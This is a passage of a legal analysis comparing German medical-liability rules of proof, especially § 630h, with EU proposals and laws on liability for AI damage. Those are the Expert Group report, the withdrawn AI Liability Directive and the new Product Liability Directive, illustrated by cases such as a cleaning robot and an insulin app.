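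A patient can usually sue one hospital, but an AI product may combine parts from several companies. For such products, the experts propose joint liability within "commercial and technological units". In their example, a burglar alarm fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another the smart home system and a third the software platform, and the three have contracts about how their products work together. If the owner can show that the fault lay with at least one of them, he can claim the full loss from any of them without proving which was responsible. To decide whether products form a unit, courts would consider joint marketing, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. An ordinary internet provider would normally fall outside the unit.

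This rule works well against companies that divide a product between them and then blame each other. It goes further than § 630h, which has no rule on several suppliers. But the owner must still rule out causes outside the unit, and suppliers form a unit only if they have a contract or similar cooperation between them. The same uncertainty about who caused the harm can arise in a hospital. In another of the experts' examples, a surgical robot cuts a patient's artery, and nobody can tell whether the surgeon made a mistake or the robot failed to follow the surgeon's movements correctly. In some legal systems the patient might get no compensation, although one of the two must have caused the injury.

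Finally, a hospital must keep records and show them to the patient because it has a treatment relationship with her, whereas a pedestrian injured by a robot has no such relationship with its owner. The proposed duties to log and disclose data would give the pedestrian similar access to records, and strict liability would relieve her of proving fault if the robot were dangerous enough to qualify. People whom AI harms only financially would gain less. The experts note that some countries' tort law compensates purely economic loss only under extra conditions or not at all, and easier proof does not help if the law does not recognise the loss.

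### Bertolini and Episcopo's criticism

The European Parliament study cites a 2021 comment on the report by Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, who think the experts relied too much on rules of proof. They call conditions such as "disproportionate difficulties" too vague to apply consistently. They add that a victim who no longer has to prove a defect may still be unable to prove causation, and that the law will remain as fragmented as before if each country decides how to ease the burden.

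Their most practical objection is that a company can avoid the presumption by handing over its logs, leaving the victim to pay an engineer to find the relevant part and interpret it. This may cost more than a small claim is worth. They add that proving a breach of safety rules may also require an expensive technical investigation. If a breach is proven, they would hold the manufacturer or operator liable without further enquiry. More generally, they prefer strict liability for one clearly identified party, with separate rules for each type of technology.

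The objection about logs is convincing. B's case against A is easy only because A refuses to disclose anything. German patients can have the Medical Service review a suspected error free of charge, but the experts proposed no comparable help for victims of AI. Automatic liability for any breach of safety rules is harder to defend, because the breach may have had nothing to do with the harm. Under Finding 24, the defendant can at least prove that the two were unrelated.

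The closest thing to a reply is *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* (2022), by Koch, Borghetti and five colleagues. Four of the seven had belonged to the Expert Group. The *Response* agrees with the critics that no single regime suits all AI. It suggests that presuming a breach of duty, as some countries already do for keepers of animals, could be a middle way between ordinary fault liability and strict liability. It still supports the six factors, the reversal of the burden of proving fault, and joint liability for units.

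Koch and colleagues are wary, however, of going further on causation. They warn that reversing the burden of proof often decides the case, because what the victim cannot prove may be just as hard for the defendant to disprove. They also ask why someone hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one. They would first consider milder measures, such as duties to log and disclose data. Their argument is a fair reason for caution about copying the German rule on gross errors, but it relies on logging and disclosure, which Bertolini and Episcopo had criticised for their cost to victims.

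## How much of the German approach reached EU law on AI?

The Expert Group's report was only advice. Three years later, the European Commission turned part of it into a draft law, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), on proof in fault-based claims for AI damage. The directive never took effect, and the surviving rules of proof are in the EU's law on defective products.

### From the expert report to the proposal

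In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission traces the preparatory work back to the Expert Group. It also calls the tools that national legal systems already use to ease proof "helpful reference points", but it does not name § 630h or any other national rule of proof.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) comes a little closer. One of the policy options it compares was to presume causation when a company had broken the AI Act's safety requirements. A footnote says that the Expert Group had recommended this approach and that it is "known from some national tort laws", but does not name the countries. The best match among the group's recommendations is finding 24, on breaches of safety rules, which the experts had not linked to German medical law.

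The Commission also relied on the *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Geistfeld, Karner and Koch, 2023), completed in November 2020. Geistfeld and colleagues started from Germanic legal systems because the two Europeans among them knew those best. But their case studies were self-driving vehicles, lawnmowers and harvesters, and drones, and they made no policy recommendations. They did explain that prima facie evidence may not help early victims of AI, because courts will at first lack the experience to know which course of events is typical.

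The link to § 630h is therefore indirect. The Commission drew on the work of the Expert Group, which had used § 630h as one example among several.

### Why the Commission rejected a full reversal

In October 2020 Parliament had gone further, asking for strict liability for high-risk AI and for operators of other AI to be liable unless they could prove that they were not at fault. The European Commission decided against such a reversal of the burden of proof. It argued that a rebuttable presumption interferes least with national law, and doubted that governments would agree to anything stronger. It also feared that a reversal would put victims of AI in a better position than victims of other technologies, when the aim was to give both the same protection. Finally, 54 of 86 business respondents to its consultation had opposed shifting the burden.

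Business opposition cannot have been the decisive reason, because the Commission kept a version of another idea that just as many businesses opposed (54 of 86). That idea was to let courts draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose information.

The argument from equal protection is more serious, but it does not rule out reversing the burden of proof. If AI makes a fault much harder to trace, a reversal might restore equality, as Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned for patients in 1979. Presumptions and reversals also differ less in Germany than the Commission suggests, because they have the same effect there once they apply.

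### Article 3: access to evidence

Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems, whose makers and users have duties under the AI Act to document or record information. An example in the Commission's impact assessment shows why a victim would need that information. A cleaning robot fails to recognise a colourful pram in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, drives into the pram and injures the baby. The father saw the accident but cannot tell whether the cause was faulty image recognition, a missed software update, an inattentive remote supervisor or someone interfering with the sensors.

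Under Article 3, he could ask the cleaning company or the robot's provider for the relevant evidence. If they refused, he could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing, if he had enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court would order only what was necessary and proportionate, and could protect trade secrets. Once he had sued, the court could also order companies that were not defendants to disclose evidence, but only after he had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

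If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the father wanted data to show that nobody had cleaned the robot's sensors, the court would presume that nobody had. The company could still prove that the sensors were clean. Refusing a private request before any court order would not trigger the presumption.

Article 3 was weaker than the German rule on medical records. A hospital that fails to record a necessary major measure is presumed not to have taken it. Article 3 covered only evidence that the defendant had, so a company that had kept no logs would have avoided its presumption because it could not disobey an order to hand them over. The Commission conceded in the impact assessment that some victims' claims would fail because nobody had recorded the information they needed. The Expert Group's presumption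 for missing logs would have helped them.

### Article 4: from the fault to the output

Even with proof that the sensors were dirty, the father would have to show that the dirt made the robot misread the scene. Article 4 would have presumed this link on three conditions:

- The defendant, or someone for whom it was responsible, had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove the breach unless the court presumed it under Article 3.
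- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the AI system's output or its failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that this output or failure caused the damage.

The European Commission gives two examples of how to apply the second condition. A company's use of a system outside its permitted area has probably influenced the output if the damage happens there, but a failure to register the system with an authority has not.

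Other limits depended on the defendant and the system. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system had to prove one of five listed failures:

- unsuitable training or testing data;
- too little transparency;
- no effective human oversight;
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity;
- failure to correct or recall an unsafe system at once.

Poor record-keeping was not on the list. The provider could also block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. It applied against private users only if they had interfered with how the system worked or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

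The table compares Article 4 with the German rule on gross errors.

| | § 630h, paragraph 5 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the breach | Gross | Any relevant breach |
| Required link | The error could in principle cause this kind of injury | The breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the output |
| What the court presumes | The error caused the injury | The breach caused the output |
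| What the claimant still proves | The injury | The damage, and that the output caused it |

Article 4 required less serious misconduct than § 630h but stronger evidence of causation. A 10 per cent chance could suffice in the pelvic-fracture case, but a court would probably not consider that "reasonably likely", the standard in Article 4.

The presumption also covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, not the link between that output and the injury. Suppose an AI system screens X-rays without a doctor and misses a fracture. Article 4 could have helped the patient prove that poor training data led to the miss. She would still have had to prove that her bone would have healed properly if the system had found the fracture. § 630h presumes this after a gross error.

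### What the proposal left alone

Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human decision that only took AI advice into account. In the impact assessment, the Commission applied this to software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor who then decides. It reasoned that the doctor's act is identifiable, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. This is right for a claim against the doctor but less convincing for a claim against the developer. The patient would still have to find out why the software gave bad advice, and the doctor may have had good reason to trust it.

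Article 1(4) of the proposal also let member states keep or adopt rules that were better for claimants, and recital 14 expressly mentions reversals of the burden of proof. So § 630h would have stayed in force, and German courts could have continued extending the gross-error rule to new professions.

### Too much or too little?

Among businesses, 41 per cent opposed presuming causation after a breach of safety duties, while 30 per cent supported it. Small firms were more supportive. The European Commission suspected that companies had answered as potential defendants and forgotten that AI might harm them too.

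Some academics doubted that the proposal was necessary. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, welcomed the product liability reform that the Commission had proposed on the same day, but questioned whether the EU needed a second directive at that stage of the technology. The Commission's own evidence partly supported him. The Commission had found no court cases in which the problem had arisen, because most of the AI systems concerned were not yet on the market.

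Hacker (2022) thought the proposals did not go far enough. He wanted strict liability for high-risk AI that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving vehicles and medical AI. He would accept rebuttable presumptions for AI such as credit scoring, where even a good system has to turn some people down. Hacker also wrote the complementary impact assessment that Parliament's research service published in September 2024. It criticised the Commission for examining strict liability too briefly and recommended a wider regulation covering software, but it is not independent support for his view.

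Bertolini had criticised the Expert Group for relying on rules of proof. In a July 2025 study for the European Parliament, he recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The victim would then not have to investigate who was careless.

One reason to avoid such investigations is their cost. Lawyers consulted for the Commission estimated that the involvement of AI would add between about €6,500 and €58,000 to the legal fees for a claim in Austria. Disclosure and presumptions might reduce these costs, but the victim would still need an expert. Hacker and Bertolini's argument is the stronger one for injuries from medical AI.

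### The withdrawal

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement, and it promised to assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. According to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October.

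Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for the proposal, blamed lobbying by the technology industry. Others pointed to pressure from the United States, since the announcement came on the day Vice-President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure had caused the change and said the EU wanted to cut red tape to become more competitive.

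The official reason is plausible but incomplete. When the Commission consulted on the plan, authorities from only five member states replied, and they disagreed. At a later workshop, most governments preferred to wait and see. But governments had been hesitant from the start, so their hesitation does not explain why the Commission gave up in February 2025, while Parliament's legal affairs committee was still working on the text. The wider push for deregulation explains the timing better.

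### What the Product Liability Directive now does

The new Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU liability landscape shifts as AI-enabled devices face diverging MDR, PLD rules*. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market or into service after that date. Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft of a new Product Liability Act to implement the directive in September 2025.

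The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not at fault, but it can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. It is not limited to high-risk AI, but unlike Article 3 of the withdrawn proposal, it applies only after the claimant has sued. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. The court may require a party to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which partly answers the objection that victims would have to pay an engineer to interpret the logs.

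Article 10 starts from the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of that damage.
- An obvious malfunction during normal or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

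If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The recitals give machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as examples. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

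The presumption for undisclosed evidence resembles the German rule on missing records. The presumption for typical damage resembles prima facie evidence but is harder to defeat. Article 10 has no equivalent of the rule on gross errors, because liability does not depend on the manufacturer's conduct.

Hogan Lovells adds that courts can already impose a "secondary burden of proof" when the defendant holds the decisive information. The firm expects courts to do this more often in cases involving opaque AI systems. This could in effect force manufacturers and operators to disclose how their systems work.

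### An insulin app under three rules

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an AI app that reads her glucose sensor and controls her insulin pump. One night it delivers 12 units of insulin when she needed 2. Her blood sugar falls so low that she suffers lasting brain damage. The developer had released the latest update without testing its accuracy. Nobody can explain why the model produced that dose, and an expert estimates a 40 per cent chance that testing would have prevented the mistake.

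If she relies on the developer's failure to test, she loses under the ordinary German standard of proof. The table shows how three other rules would treat her claim.

| Rule | What she must prove | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gross-error rule, applied by analogy | Releasing the update untested was a gross failure that could cause such an injury | The failure caused her injury |
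| Withdrawn Article 4 | The developer broke the accuracy requirement, this probably influenced the dose, and the dose injured her | The breach led to the wrong dose |
| Article 10, in force | An obvious malfunction in normal use injured her, and the injury is typical of an overdose | The app was defective and the defect caused her injury |

The analogy with gross errors is plausible because the Bundesgerichtshof has already extended the rule to an emergency-call service. But a court would have to extend it to software developers and then decide whether this failure was gross, in an industry with fewer settled standards than medicine. If the court ruled for her on both points, the 40 per cent estimate would not defeat her claim.

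Under Article 4 she would not have needed to prove a gross failure. She might not have met the second condition, because the proposal did not define "reasonably likely" and a court might not have accepted a probability of 40 per cent. If the app had only recommended a dose and she had injected it herself, the developer could also have argued that recital 15 excluded her claim.

Article 10 is the easiest route. She does not have to prove fault, so it does not matter whether testing would have prevented the mistake. The developer would have to prove, for example, that the app had worked correctly and the pump had failed.

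Her case would be harder if the app had delivered 4 units instead of 3, because she could not point to an obvious malfunction. She would need to show a breach of safety rules, or persuade the court that a defect was likely but too difficult to prove. Hogan Lovells reports a proposal to exclude medical devices from the AI Act. If it is adopted, she might no longer be able to rely on that Act's safety rules, but she could still rely on the separate rules for medical devices.

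Product liability does not help the patient if the app worked as designed and somebody used it carelessly. If a nurse at her clinic entered the wrong body weight, the patient would have to sue the clinic, and § 630h would apply. If a home-care company she had no contract with made the same mistake, she would have to rely on general German tort law, where the burden of proof on causation could shift to the company only if its failure was gross.

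The directive also protects only natural persons, and it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Her employer could not claim for a contract it lost while she was ill. A tenant also could not claim if a landlord rejected him because faulty scoring software wrongly rated him as unreliable. Article 4 could have made fault-based claims for such losses easier to prove, but only where national law compensates the loss.
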